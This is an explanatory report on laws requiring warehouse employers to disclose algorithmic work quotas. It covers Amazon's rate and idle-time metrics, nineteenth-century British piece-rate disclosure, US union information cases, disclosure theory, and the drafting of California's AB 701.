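# Laws that make employers disclose algorithmic work quotas, and what they show about explanation requirements

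## How algorithmic work quotas operate and what a law can make employers disclose

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor, rate or discipline work. It is most visible in app-based jobs such as ride-hailing and food delivery, and in large warehouses, where the scanner that directs a worker to an item also records how quickly the worker got there. Warehouses usually set quotas, which require a certain work speed or output in a set time, and workers who miss them can be disciplined. The legal definition of a quota varies by state, and employers dispute it.

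Since 2022 several US states, beginning with California under AB 701, have required large warehouses to disclose their quotas to workers. European law gives app-based workers rights to information about the software that manages them. These laws are an early test of the wider idea that people directed or judged by an automated system should learn how it works and have some way to challenge it.

Most of the public detail about quotas concerns Amazon, which in 2023 employed nearly 80 percent of the workers in US warehouses with more than 1,000 staff. That figure comes from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor issues and published an investigation of the company in December 2024. Its staff interviewed 135 workers, who had answered a call for stories and so were probably unhappier than average. The *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens* (2020), a sworn statement that an Amazon human resources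 director made for a New York lawsuit, gives the company's side. Neither account is neutral, but they agree on most of how the quotas work.

### From a scan to a warning

A worker starts a shift by scanning a badge at a workstation, then scans items, bins and packages. Each scan records the time and the worker's name. Software uses these records to calculate two main measures.

One measure is the rate, the number of items a worker handles per hour. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee about expected rates of up to 350 an hour for putting items into storage, 450 for picking them out and 600 for sealing small packages by machine. A rate of 600 an hour is one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. The other measure is time off task, when a worker's scanner or station records no activity. In 2020, according to Stephens, the system added up every gap of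 more than five minutes, left out paid breaks and lunch, and let managers exempt other gaps, such as those caused by a fault at the station.

Slow workers have trouble meeting the rate, while workers who leave the station can accumulate too much time off task even if they are fast. One worker told the committee of having to average 13 seconds between scans. Over nine working hours at that rate, a ten-minute restroom trip adds about a quarter of a second to the average time per item, which is easy to make up. But the same trip uses a third of the 30 minutes of time off task that could lead to discipline.

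The employer then compares the worker's rate with a standard. Stephens described two thresholds at Amazon. The company set the target at the 25th percentile of the previous five weeks' speeds, so that three quarters of workers already met it, and reset it at least once a quarter, sometimes weekly in busy periods. Discipline started much lower, with the slowest 5 percent. A computer generated proposed warnings for those workers, who could not see them. Managers reviewed the proposals each week and "frequently" dropped them, and they had to hold what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation before issuing any warning. Leaked manuals from Canada suggest that the software has a larger role there. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes a system that "automatically" identifies workers for termination. Both accounts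 could be true if the software identifies the workers and a manager approves the action.

Time off task had its own series of penalties. Under Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), undated instructions for managers at one New York warehouse, managers were supposed to find the "top offender" on each shift, hear that person's reasons and subtract any time with a good excuse. If 30 to 59 minutes remained, the worker got a first written warning. An hour in one day, or a second offense of 30 minutes within twelve months, brought a final warning. Two hours in one day, or 30 more minutes after a final warning, meant dismissal. The penalties depended on fixed thresholds, but managers chose whom to question by comparing workers on the same shift.

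In December 2023, a manager at a warehouse of about a million square feet gave a worker a written warning for idle time. The system had logged 48 idle minutes, and the worker said the time was spent on several trips to the restroom. The manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued the warning for the other 34.

Amazon's terminology had also changed by 2024. That year it told the committee that "unknown idle time" starts to count after 30 cumulative minutes, and that "time off task" means more than an hour of it. A worker who had learned the 2020 meaning of "time off task" would have misread the 2024 one, so a disclosed threshold is of little use without a definition of what it measures.

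### Fixed numbers, rankings and learned targets

Whether a worker can know the passing level in advance depends mostly on the kind of standard at the comparison step.

A fixed quota is a number stated in advance, such as 100 items an hour. The traditional way to arrive at one is an engineered standard. Infios' *Engineered labor standards*, a software vendor's guide, describes industrial engineers who split a task into movements (travel, reach, grasp, move, release), time each repeatedly, and add allowances for rest, restroom use and unavoidable delays. The result can be a formula instead of a single number. In an example from another vendor, Easy Metrics' *Data Driven Labor Standards* (2023), an engineer watches 30 minutes of picking that covers one order, 14 order lines, 23 cases and 315 feet of travel, and then has to find the coefficients in something like:

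expected time = a × orders + b × lines + c × cases + d × feet travelled

When a quota is a fixed number, the worker can know before the shift how much work it requires. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New Jersey worker whom Amazon warned in 2017 for scanning 164 items an hour against a target of about 175. With that target and a running count, the worker could have spotted the shortfall of about 11 items an hour during the shift. Amazon may have based the target on co-workers' past speeds, as it did in 2020, but once announced, the target doesn't change until the next reset.

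Under a peer-relative standard, the passing level depends on how fast the group works. Amazon told the committee in 2024 that it compares each eligible worker's week with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5 percent may face discipline. A worker who knows this rule still can't know what speed will be enough in a given week. At one warehouse, a kiosk displayed each worker's percentile on Thursdays. An internal Amazon document from 2020 partly addressed the problem by limiting discipline to workers who were in the bottom 5 percent and also at or below half the expected rate, so anyone above half the rate was safe. The committee could not establish whether Amazon had kept this limit.

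These two kinds are ordinary products. Oracle's *Labor Management*, a module of its warehouse software, rates each employee against colleagues or against engineered standards.

The newer kind of quota is a target from a model trained on data. Lucas Systems' *Machine learning makes warehouse managers more productive* contrasts an engineer's predefined model, which uses a handful of variables, with algorithms that find patterns in a warehouse's own records. For an MIT project, Channing and Nunez fitted 96 such models to predict task times from inputs that included location, season, customer, equipment and the worker's experience. They found that the records were noisy and that distance had little bearing on how long a task took, which is a problem for any formula that allots time by distance.

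An employer could choose to show workers the time a learned target predicts for each task, but workers could not calculate that time by hand or count on it staying the same after the model is retrained. If experience is an input, two people may get different times for the same pallet. Learned targets may also be harder to meet. Easy Metrics' *Turbocharge your Industrial Engineering Practice with Data Driven Labor Standards* advertises the company's learned standards as "tighter" and more accurate than engineered ones, based on its own comparisons.

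It is unclear how often employers discipline anyone on such a target. Lucas presents its models as planning tools, and Channing and Nunez only proposed testing bonuses and promotions based on theirs. The problems so far have also been in planning. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* that Amazon managers repeatedly overrode an AI staffing system that they thought missed the context.

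### What warehouse workers understood

What warehouse workers believe about the rules can differ from what is written. The best evidence on their beliefs comes from *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025). Cheon spent two years following three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. This took a few hours a week at first and at least twenty hours a week during two later periods. The researchers also collected the 2,500 most-discussed posts from each community. Cheon then interviewed 16 workers for an average of 81 minutes each. The interviewees, none of them managers, came from 16 warehouses in 12 states, had between six months and five years on the job, and were mostly in their twenties.

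The sample is small, and the study may well understate the confusion because people who discuss their metrics online probably know more about them than most of their colleagues. The forum observation ended in June 2022, within months of the first quota law taking effect, so it roughly describes the situation before disclosure.

Several of these workers had not learned from Amazon that it was timing them. One found out in the first week, when a manager mentioned the worker's package count and the worker wondered how anyone knew it. They looked for answers on the forums more than they asked managers or colleagues on the floor, where workstations are spaced apart and there is little time to talk.

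The workers' understanding of the rules was partly right. One interviewee said that two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal, which matches the New York guidelines. Another thought that two or three minutes away from the scanner would raise a flag, but the threshold in those guidelines and in Stephens's statement was five. A third said that managers treated 99.6 percent of the target rate as underperformance, although Stephens said that only the slowest 5 percent were open to discipline. Practice may differ between buildings, and managers may push harder than the written policy, so it is hard to say which of these beliefs were mistaken, and the workers had no way to tell.

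One picker mistakenly assumed the computer logged everything, until a transfer to a job without a scanner, where a manager explained that "we put it in the computer manually." Managers have a good deal of power over the record. They can clear a gap that the system logged wrongly, and one interviewee described managers who edited hours to protect their own figures. Some interviewees said staying on good terms with a manager helped keep their data accurate.

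Workers also manipulated the tracking system. Pickers who drew a bad route logged out for five minutes so that the system gave it to someone else. One printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them all from one spot. A worker with ten copies of a book scanned one copy ten times and then shelved the pile. Friends covered each other's restroom trips by scanning an item at the absent worker's station. Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks using the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of "work games", in which workers gain some control over a dull job while still serving the employer's output goals, since most of the tricks are meant to keep the rate up.

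Employers often keep such systems obscure so that workers cannot manipulate them. The study weakens that argument, because gaming was common while the rules were still obscure. But it had no comparison group with full disclosure, so it doesn't show that disclosure would leave gaming unchanged. Gaming also matters more when workers are ranked against each other, because pickers who walk the aisles look slower than those who scan printed barcodes instead.

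### Notice, data, explanation and contestation

A law can intervene at four points in this sequence. Notice means the employer tells workers about a rule before applying it, including the target, the definition of idle time and the penalty for each level. Access to one's own data means workers can see the records of how fast they worked, which the quota laws call work speed data. An explanation is an account of why the rule or system produced a particular person's result. Contestation means workers can challenge the decision before someone who can change it.

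The restroom warning shows how notice, access, explanation and contestation differ. With notice, the worker would have known that the limit was 30 minutes and that the walk to the restroom was excused but the time inside was not. With access to the log, the worker could have checked the 48 minutes. The warning letter did give an explanation of sorts, since it listed the total, the exemption and the remainder. With a right to contest the warning, the worker could have argued that the 14-minute exemption was too short, and someone other than the manager who did the subtraction would have heard the argument.

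Employers may already offer some of this by choice. Under Amazon's New York guidelines, staff with at least 90 days' service could appeal certain penalties to the site leader or to a panel with a majority of hourly workers, but temporary agency workers could not. Amazon's kiosks showed workers their productivity figures, yet workers told the news site Motherboard, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that they could not see how much time off task they had built up.

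The importance of each disclosure requirement depends on the kind of standard the employer uses. If the standard is a fixed number, notice and access to one's own data are nearly enough, because workers can subtract their output from the quota to see how far they fell short. If the standard is a ranking, a worker's own records show very little without the speeds of co-workers, so a law may also need to cover "aggregated" data, the combined records of similar workers. If a machine-learning model sets the time allowed for a task, workers may be notified only of that fact. They then depend almost entirely on the explanation and on someone having the authority to overrule the model.

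Workers also benefit from knowing whom to complain to. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people involved with the industry in India, and found that workers believed human teams were making decisions that software was making. The Amazon picker made the opposite mistake. Kumar and Narayanan recommend a legal right to both an explanation and human review of critical automated decisions.

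### Three tests for a quota law

Evaluating a quota disclosure law means finding out whether the information reached workers, whether they could use it, and whether the pace of work, discipline or injuries changed.

Disclosing a quota is less simple than it sounds. Workers told the Senate committee that they learned their expected rates from whiteboards, start-of-shift meetings, scanners and kiosks, and some heard only days or weeks later that they had fallen behind. A written notice given on the first day of work may comply with a statute but be out of date the next time the quota is reset.

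Workers can use the information only if they can tell from it where they stand and can dispute a result without being punished. It also has to reach them promptly. The committee found that some warnings arrived more than ten days after the idle time in question, when few people could account for a particular half hour. Some workers had started timing themselves with a watch or keeping a notebook.

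Change is the hardest to establish because employers can replace one form of discipline with another. When Amazon suspended warnings for speed and quality in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, an internal team noticed that managers wrote more warnings for behavior, attendance and safety. Speed warnings could also drop after a new law because managers were issuing other kinds of warnings instead.

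Amazon's rate of recordable injuries fell by about 30 percent between 2019 and 2023, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 percent above that of 2017. A before-and-after comparison that starts in 2019 would wrongly attribute part of the recovery from that high to a 2022 law.

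## Disclosure of work standards before algorithms, 1891 to 2017

Employers timed and rated work long before they had software to do it, and lawmakers in Britain and the United States tried even then to make them show workers the figures. British textile workers gained a right to written details of their piece rates in 1891. In the United States, unions gained access to the data behind production standards, and in 1966 a court let a union bring its own engineer into a factory to time the work. Both the British and American arrangements relied on strong unions.

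### The particulars clause

A pieceworker is paid a price for each unit of output, so the week's pay depends on a calculation. According to *Industrial Democracy*, Webb and Webb's 1897 study of British trade unions, employers had always claimed the right to do that calculation themselves and expected workers to accept the result. Cotton price lists were so complicated that a weaver who did not know the exact details of a job could not tell whether the pay was right.

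Section 24 of the Factory and Workshop Act 1891, which became known as the particulars clause, required employers to supply, along with the work, enough detail for a worker to calculate the wage due. It applied to weavers in cotton, wool, linen and jute, and to some other cotton workers. Employers who failed to comply could be fined up to £10 unless they proved that they had given the best information they could. An 1895 legal handbook on the factory acts, edited by Redgrave and Scrivener, reprints the text.

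Parliament replaced the clause in 1895 with a longer one that covered every textile factory and dropped that excuse. Employers now had to state in writing, when they handed out the job, the rate and the details of the work that affected pay. If one rate applied to a whole room, a placard was enough, but it had to be legible and carry nothing else. Employers could not use symbols for any of the details.

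The 1895 clause also covered "automatic indicators", machines that measured output and played much the same role as a warehouse scanner. Employers had to mark the indicator's case with the number of teeth in each wheel and the diameter of the driving roller. For spinning machines with a moving carriage, they had to mark the number of spindles and the length of yarn the carriage drew out on each run. A worker could then check the dial by multiplying the two numbers. For example, 1,000 spindles drawing 64 inches each make about 1,800 yards a run.

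Employers worried that these details would reach competitors. Parliament still required employers to disclose them, but it made workers who passed them on to reveal a trade secret liable to a fine of up to £10, the same maximum that employers faced for withholding them.

### The conditions behind its success

The clause mostly helped workers check a price that their union had already agreed. Webb and Webb found that unions accepted piecework only where they could negotiate a standard price list with employers. That required jobs that could be classified. The London printers' list ran to more than 30 pages. Cabinetmakers had lists early in the nineteenth century, but patterns and processes multiplied until nobody could classify the jobs, and individual bargaining returned. A cabinetmaker with a written statement of the price would then have known what the employer had decided to pay, but would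 have had no agreed price to compare it with.

Wage arbitration also depended on an agreed standard. In the iron trade of northern England, outside umpires ruled on wages twenty times in 28 years, and both sides accepted every award. They already agreed that wages should follow the price of iron, so the umpire mainly had to establish the figures. A judge who arbitrated a Yorkshire coal dispute in 1879 had no such rule and admitted to having "not the slightest idea" what principle to apply. A right to appeal a warehouse quota could have the same problem if the law does not define an excessive quota.

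The textile unions also had a say in who enforced the clause. The government appointed an inspector, the Examiner of Particulars, whose whole job was to check that employers stated the details correctly. Employers and unions both supported the choice of T. Birtwistle, who had represented the Lancashire weavers as a union official for a generation. Birtwistle knew the trade well enough to adjust the rules to it. When hosiery firms found the clause impossible to follow literally, he suggested placards in the workrooms instead, with the union's support, according to Hansard (1900), the record of parliamentary debates.

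Coal miners worked underground and could not see the employer's agent weigh their coal at the surface. An 1860 law let them appoint a "checkweighman" at their own cost to represent them at the scale, though employers won an amendment limiting the choice to people who worked at that colliery. Parliament later strengthened the right, and by 1897 a simple majority of the miners in a pit could elect anyone who was or had been a miner. The salary came out of every pieceworker's earnings, including those of miners who had voted against it, so everyone who benefited shared the cost.

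Pay could be unfair even when it was calculated correctly. Spinners earned less when poor cotton kept breaking and they had to stop the machines, and miners earned less when managers sent them to a difficult seam. Union officials dealt with these cases one at a time. On one day in January 1892, the secretary of the Bolton spinners won a supplement of 2s. 6d. a week at one mill until the owners repaired the machines, and a one-month increase in prices at another. A written statement of rates would not have produced either result. Warehouse pickers have a similar complaint when they are assigned a bad route.

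There is little evidence that the clause worked. Webb and Webb wrote that Birtwistle had given "universal satisfaction to all parties," but they were sympathetic to unions and did not measure underpayment before and after 1891. Hansard records the home secretary saying in 1896 that no complaints had come from linen and jute workers about their version of the rules. The rules may have worked, or those workers may have had nobody to complain through.

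The clause looks weaker where it spread to trades without strong unions. In 1897 the government extended it to makers of blouses, aprons, chains and locks, among others, and a 1901 act allowed orders covering people who worked at home. J. W. Taylor, a member of Parliament, complained in 1906 that employers paid homeworkers different prices for the same kind of work, so the lowest price tended to become the going rate. He wanted employers to post a common price list and also give each worker a written note. The home secretary replied that homeworkers already got written notes and that the law gave no power to require both (Hansard, 1906). Homeworkers therefore knew their own price but not their neighbors', much like a warehouse worker who is judged against coworkers but can see only their own record.

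The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1961* (1961) repeated the duty in nearly the same words. It also required employers of cotton weavers to display the basis on which they fixed the prices, which went beyond giving notice of a rate and some way toward explaining it.

### American unions and the time study

US law instead gave unions a right to information, as part of the employer's duty to bargain in good faith under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the act, and federal courts review its orders. By the 1950s the courts had settled that employers must give unions the relevant information they need to represent workers, including in disputes over how a contract applies to a particular job. Spanish and Italian law later gave unions comparable rights to information about algorithms.

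In *National Labor Relations Board v. Otis Elevator Co* (1953), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the company to give a union the data behind a disputed work standard. Managers had brought their file to a meeting, but it was too long and complicated for the union to analyze there. The company had refused to provide copies or to let the union's own time-study engineer observe the job. The court did not order the company to admit the engineer, because the union could ask its members how the job was done.

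The Second Circuit went further in *Fafnir Bearing Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1966). Fafnir made ball bearings in Connecticut and set more than 10,000 new piece rates a year. For each one, an industrial engineer estimated how many units an average employee could make in an hour at a normal pace. Workers at or below that standard got a minimum wage, and those who doubled it earned twice as much. Under the contract, an average qualified worker making a normal effort should be able to earn 5 percent above the standard rate for the job.

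The union challenged several rates, and in February 1963 the company handed over all its time-study records. Kermit Mead, the time-study director of the local's parent union, the United Automobile Workers, reviewed them but could not tell whether the rates complied with the contract. Company representatives could not explain a 5 percent "adjustment factor." On another job, the engineer had multiplied the observed time by 90 percent. Rate-setters do this when they judge that the worker they observed was slower than normal. If a part took 60 seconds to make, the adjustment would cut the allowed time to 54 seconds and raise the standard from 60 parts an hour to about 67. Nobody could tell from the records whether the worker had actually been slow.

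Mead asked to time the jobs independently. The company refused, arguing that it had already disclosed everything it had and that the arbitrator could do a new study if the dispute got that far. The court sided with the union. Taking all 10,000 rates to arbitration was impractical, and without its own study the union would have to guess which ones to take, which the judges called "a game of blind man's bluff." But a union could insist on a study only when it was essential to representing workers and would not unduly disrupt production. The court also accepted that an unscrupulous union could use studies to harass an employer.

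Better information may have reduced the number of disputes. The union told the court that its time-study department had examined more than 2,400 disputed rates between 1962 and 1965. It said the department found half of the complaints unjustified and dropped them, and settled 99 percent of the rest without arbitration, which would leave about a dozen that went to an arbitrator. The figures come from a brief in which the union wanted its studies to look useful, but it had little reason to exaggerate how often its members were wrong.

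Other courts followed, including the Eighth Circuit, which held in *Hamburg Shirt Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1969) that a union could independently verify every factor behind a piece rate, such as allowances for thread breakage, machine downtime and fatigue. The nearest equivalent for a target set by a machine-learning model would be to let a union's expert run test cases, because the training records alone would not show whether the allowed time is reasonable.

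In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court limited employers' duty to disclose information to unions. The case was about aptitude tests, not work rates. In 1971, ten employees of the Michigan power company applied for six openings as instrument technicians. None reached the passing score, and the company hired people from outside their bargaining unit. The union argued that the testing was unfair and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each applicant's score.

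The company gave the union its studies of how well the tests predicted performance, an outside consultant's report, sample questions, details of the scoring and the scores without names. It offered to reveal an employee's score if that employee consented, and to show the full test to a psychologist chosen by the union. The union refused both offers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board had gone too far in ordering the company to give the test directly to the union, because a leak would have made the test worthless. The company could also require employees' consent before releasing their scores by name, since there was evidence that co-workers had harassed low scorers, some of whom had left. The majority rejected any rule that a union's need for information always outweighs other interests. Federal appeals courts were still applying the decision in 2024.

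The Court's reasoning gives employers less support for keeping a work-rating system secret on the grounds that workers would game it. The Court relied on the fact that a test loses its value once people have seen the questions. Knowing that a quota is 100 items an hour does not help anyone fake the 100 items. The privacy argument applies better, because a worker who disputes a ranking may need to see co-workers' speeds. Removing names would usually protect privacy, as it did for the test scores, except in groups small enough for people to guess who is who.

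The American duty benefited only workers with a union. An employee without one had no right under it to see a time study or repeat it.

### When disclosure changes behavior

The quota laws give information mainly to individual workers, but theories of public disclosure are also relevant. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 policies in the United States and elsewhere, including nutrition labels, company accounts and school report cards. They found that such policies often fail because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is for.

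Fung, Graham and colleagues say disclosure succeeds in two steps. People must first build the information into decisions they already make, and the organization that discloses it must then change what it does in response. A food company might change a recipe, for example, if enough shoppers read the label and buy something else. *Sunlight Solution*, a review of their book in The American Prospect, lists other conditions: a lack of information must be a substantial cause of the problem, people must be able to agree on how to measure performance, and users must be willing and able to act. In an earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2003), the same scholars warned that the people who benefit, including employees, are seldom organized enough to keep a disclosure system going.

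By this account, quota laws should work best where the standard is a fixed number and workers get it in time to use it. They should do much less where workers are judged against their peers, because workers cannot know the passing level in advance. Employers will probably look for loopholes, such as arguing that a standard is not a quota, and lawmakers would need to keep closing them. Warehouse workers also respond to disclosure differently from shoppers. A shopper can respond to a bad label by choosing another product, but a worker who learns of a high quota may work faster, which gives the employer no reason to lower it. Pressure on the employer would have to come from people quitting, complaining together or suing.

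Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) blames the politics of passing such laws, the incentives of the organizations that must disclose, and above all people's limited ability to use the information. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) argues that policymakers sometimes have to decide which problems need real regulation and then regulate them. *Defending Disclosure*, a response in the same Regulatory Review series, objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

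If their argument holds for warehouses, employers would add a quota notice to the forms that new workers sign, few workers would read it closely, and the pace of work would stay the same. Legislators who did not want to limit work speeds could pass a disclosure law and say they had dealt with the problem. Any improvement would come from rules that restrict quotas directly. The claim that people cannot use disclosed information is the least convincing part of the argument here, because much of the evidence concerns fine print that people see once and skip, while a warehouse quota can be a single number that matters every hour of the shift.

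The particulars clause seems to be a counterexample to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, though they could reply that the regulation came from the negotiated price list and the written details only helped unions enforce it. Quota laws allow a better test because they apply to warehouses with and without organized workers. If Fung and colleagues are right, discipline and work speeds should change more where a union or another group collects the notices and acts on them. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, organized workplaces should do no better than the rest unless their workers have also won limits on the quotas.

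## How California wrote the first warehouse quota law, 2019 to 2021

California's AB 701 combined disclosure with direct limits on quotas. Lorena Gonzalez, the Democratic state Assembly member from San Diego who wrote the bill, also wanted state regulators to write a safety standard covering the pace of warehouse work. Lawmakers cut that provision less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill in September 2021. Without it, the law depended much more on workers using the information they received.

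### Dismissals and injuries

In April 2019 Colin Lecher of The Verge, a technology news site, published documents from a case before the National Labor Relations Board. In one of them, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company had dismissed hundreds of workers (about 300, according to Amazon) at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. The lawyer also wrote that Amazon's system generated warnings and terminations without a supervisor's input, though the company said supervisors could override it. In a sworn statement a year later, Stephens described a larger role for managers.

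Gonzalez complained of Amazon warehouses that "use algorithms to enforce dangerous work speeds," according to California Insider's *California Legislature Passes Bill Targeting Warehouse Productivity Quotas*. But most of the argument for the bill was about injuries. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), a staff analysis for a July hearing, cited federal data for 2018 showing that warehouse workers were injured almost twice as often as private-sector workers in general. It also cited a December 2019 analysis of Amazon's own records by the Athena Coalition, a group that campaigns against the company's practices, which found that Amazon's workers were injured nearly twice as often as others in the warehouse sector. About 75 percent of the reported injuries were sprains, torn ligaments and similar muscle and joint damage. Close to 90 percent forced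 workers to miss work or accept lighter duties, and those who missed work were away for five and a half weeks on average.

The figures show that Amazon's warehouses were more dangerous than others, but not that quotas were the cause. Other companies used quotas too, and the staff had no figures comparing warehouses with and without quotas. The analysis also cited a 33 percent rise in Amazon's injury rate between 2016 and 2019, but 2019 was an unusually bad year.

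Gonzalez had tried to regulate quotas in 2020 with AB 3056, which would have stopped employers from counting legally required breaks, restroom trips or time spent reporting a violation against a worker's quota. The bill died on the Senate floor. According to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 701 (Gonzalez) Warehouse Distribution Centers* (2021), a letter opposing the next bill, an early version of AB 3056 had the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, set the quotas, but that provision lasted only a week.

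Gonzalez introduced AB 701 on February 16, 2021. Its sponsors were the Teamsters union's California lobbying arm, the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center.

### What AB 701 requires

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), added sections 2100 to 2112 to the state's Labor Code. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across all their warehouses in California. The count includes employees of companies under common control, as well as agency workers if the employer controls their wages, hours or working conditions. The law defines warehouses by industry codes, which include general warehousing, wholesalers and online retailers but exclude farm product warehouses. Only "nonexempt" employees, broadly those entitled to overtime, have rights under the law.

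Under section 2100, a quota is a standard that requires a worker to perform at a specified speed, complete a number of tasks or handle an amount of material within a period no longer than a shift. The worker must also risk an adverse action, such as discipline or dismissal, for missing it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, guidance from January 2022, gives 200 packages an hour as an example. It also includes clearing every package from a conveyor belt, where the belt's speed sets the quota even if nobody announces a number. Amazon later argued that its comparisons between workers were not quotas.

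Section 2101 requires employers to give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them, including the discipline they could face for missing it. Employers must give new workers this description when they are hired, and had until January 31, 2022 to give it to existing workers. The section doesn't mention later changes to quotas, but employers have a reason to announce them because section 2102 bars discipline for missing an undisclosed quota. An employer that raised a quota from 100 to 120 items an hour without telling workers could presumably discipline only those who fell below 100.

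Section 2102 also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom (including reasonable walking time) or complying with workplace safety law. It sets no maximum speed. Under the department's guidance, a quota is illegal if a worker who takes the permitted time will fail to meet it. Suppose an employer demands 1,600 packages in eight paid hours, or 200 an hour. A worker who takes two ten-minute rest breaks and spends ten minutes on restroom trips has seven and a half hours left, and must pack about 213 an hour. The quota is legal if the worker can safely keep up that pace. The notice gives only the 200 figure, so the worker has to work out the higher rate.

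The ban on discipline in section 2102 mentions breaks, safety laws and undisclosed quotas, but not bathroom use. This looks like a drafting mistake, since lawmakers added bathroom use to the preceding sentence late in the process and didn't change the ban. The department reads the section as though the ban included bathroom use.

Section 2103 requires employers to count time spent complying with safety rules as productive. Otherwise, a picker who stops scanning for ten minutes to deal with a hazard might have that time recorded as time off task. Meal and rest breaks don't count as productive time unless the worker has to stay on call.

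Under section 2104, workers who believe that a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for a written description of their quotas and the latest 90 days of their own work speed data. The data include items handled, speeds, results against the quota and the time the system classed as working or not working. Former workers can ask once, for their last 90 days on the job. An employer that doesn't monitor work speed doesn't have to provide this data.

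Descriptions of the deadline differ because two statutes apply. Section 2104 gives the employer 21 calendar days to comply with an oral or written request. Section 1198.5, an older law on personnel records, also lets a worker claim a $750 penalty, but it requires a written request and gives the employer 30 days. A worker who asks a manager out loud is therefore entitled to the data within 21 days but probably cannot claim the $750.

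Asking for data could be risky, because California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and workers who allege retaliation normally have to prove the motive. Under Section 2105, if an employer disciplines a worker within 90 days of the worker's first data request of the calendar year, or of a complaint about a quota to the employer or an agency, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The committee's staff gave the example of a worker who steals something the day after complaining. The employer could still fire that worker if it proved the theft.

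The Labor Commissioner enforces the law, and state or local agencies can demand an employer's quotas and speed data after a complaint. Workers can also sue for an injunction (a court order to comply) and recover their legal costs, but not damages. If a quota prevented compliance with state safety regulations, the court can only suspend the quota and any resulting discipline. Employees can separately sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under the 2004 Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), though AB 701 gives employers a chance to correct violations first.

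### From the first draft to the last

The February draft defined a quota only by the number of tasks or amount of material, according to *New Bill Addresses Warehouse Workers' Quotas* (Micheli, 2021). By July the definition also covered a "specified productivity speed," which more directly fits a target such as 20 seconds per item. The February draft also called for a state safety standard based partly on measurements of "safe production quotas." The July version dropped that phrase and directed Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, to propose a standard by January 2023 that took account of work pace, recovery time, repetitive motion and the relationship between quotas and injuries.

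Most of the July amendments answered objections from employers. The bill had banned quotas that prevented compliance with any "health or safety laws," and opponents asked whether this included federal health guidelines or local public health orders. Senate committees narrowed it to occupational laws in the Labor Code and Cal/OSHA's standards. Employers also pointed out that a worker who requested data every 89 days would have permanent protection against discipline, so only the first request each year now triggers this protection, though complaints have no such limit. Other amendments limited former employees to one request, so that a disgruntled one could not harass the company with repeated demands, and stopped courts from micromanaging warehouses through injunctions.

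These changes led the California Chamber of Commerce to remove its "job killer" label from the bill. In its August 3 letter, the Chamber still opposed the bill, mainly because of the Cal/OSHA standard. It argued that the standard would have the state decide how fast a warehouse could run and would duplicate an existing rule on repetitive motion injuries. It also warned that crops that had to move quickly ahead of a storm could spoil under a single speed rule. The sponsors thought the injury rates made a standard for warehouses especially important.

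The California Legislature's August 26 draft removed the standard. The draft includes no reason for the cut, which came out of the Senate Appropriations Committee, where bills are reviewed for their cost to the state. The cut met the Chamber's main remaining objection. The same amendments helped workers by adding the bathroom rule and extending the notice requirement, which had covered only new hires, to existing staff. They also exempted farm product warehouses.

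Another deletion that day, which got less attention, removed a requirement in earlier drafts that the Labor Commissioner respond to any one worker's complaint by sending everyone in the workplace a written notice of their right to complain and of the ban on retaliation. That notice might have prompted other workers to complain. Without it, workers had to learn from each other, a union or an advocacy group that someone had complained.

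In place of the standard, lawmakers gave the commissioner new enforcement duties, including an obligation to investigate any employer with a "pattern or practice" of injuries or safety violations. The September 3 draft of the California Legislature's *AB-701 Warehouse distribution centers* (2021) replaced this obligation with a numerical trigger. If a site or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the warehouse industry's average, state agencies must notify the commissioner, who may investigate but no longer has to. The trigger is easier to apply than the "pattern or practice" test. By the Athena Coalition's figures, Amazon would have met the threshold.

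### The sponsors' case and the retailers' case

The sponsors argued that quotas caused injuries by rewarding unsafe speed, and that many workers could not afford to refuse. They wrote that California's warehouse workers were 54 percent Latino and 10 percent Black, and that many saw no other job options. A coalition of 29 worker, immigrant and legal groups added that competitors had to match Amazon's delivery times, so better conditions at the biggest companies would spread through the industry.

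In the bill's findings, the legislature also argued that employers can offset a higher minimum wage by raising quotas. If both rise by 10 percent, the employer pays the same for each item and the worker has to work faster for the raise. AB 701 allows this as long as the employer discloses the higher quota and it still leaves time for breaks and safety.

The committee's staff described the limits on quotas and the credit for safety time as the two key rules, and the other provisions as ways to enforce them. They expected speed data to help workers document complaints and check whether a quota was forcing them to skip breaks. They also suggested that a written notice would let people turn down a job with an onerous quota. This would help only people who had somewhere else to work, and the sponsors said many did not.

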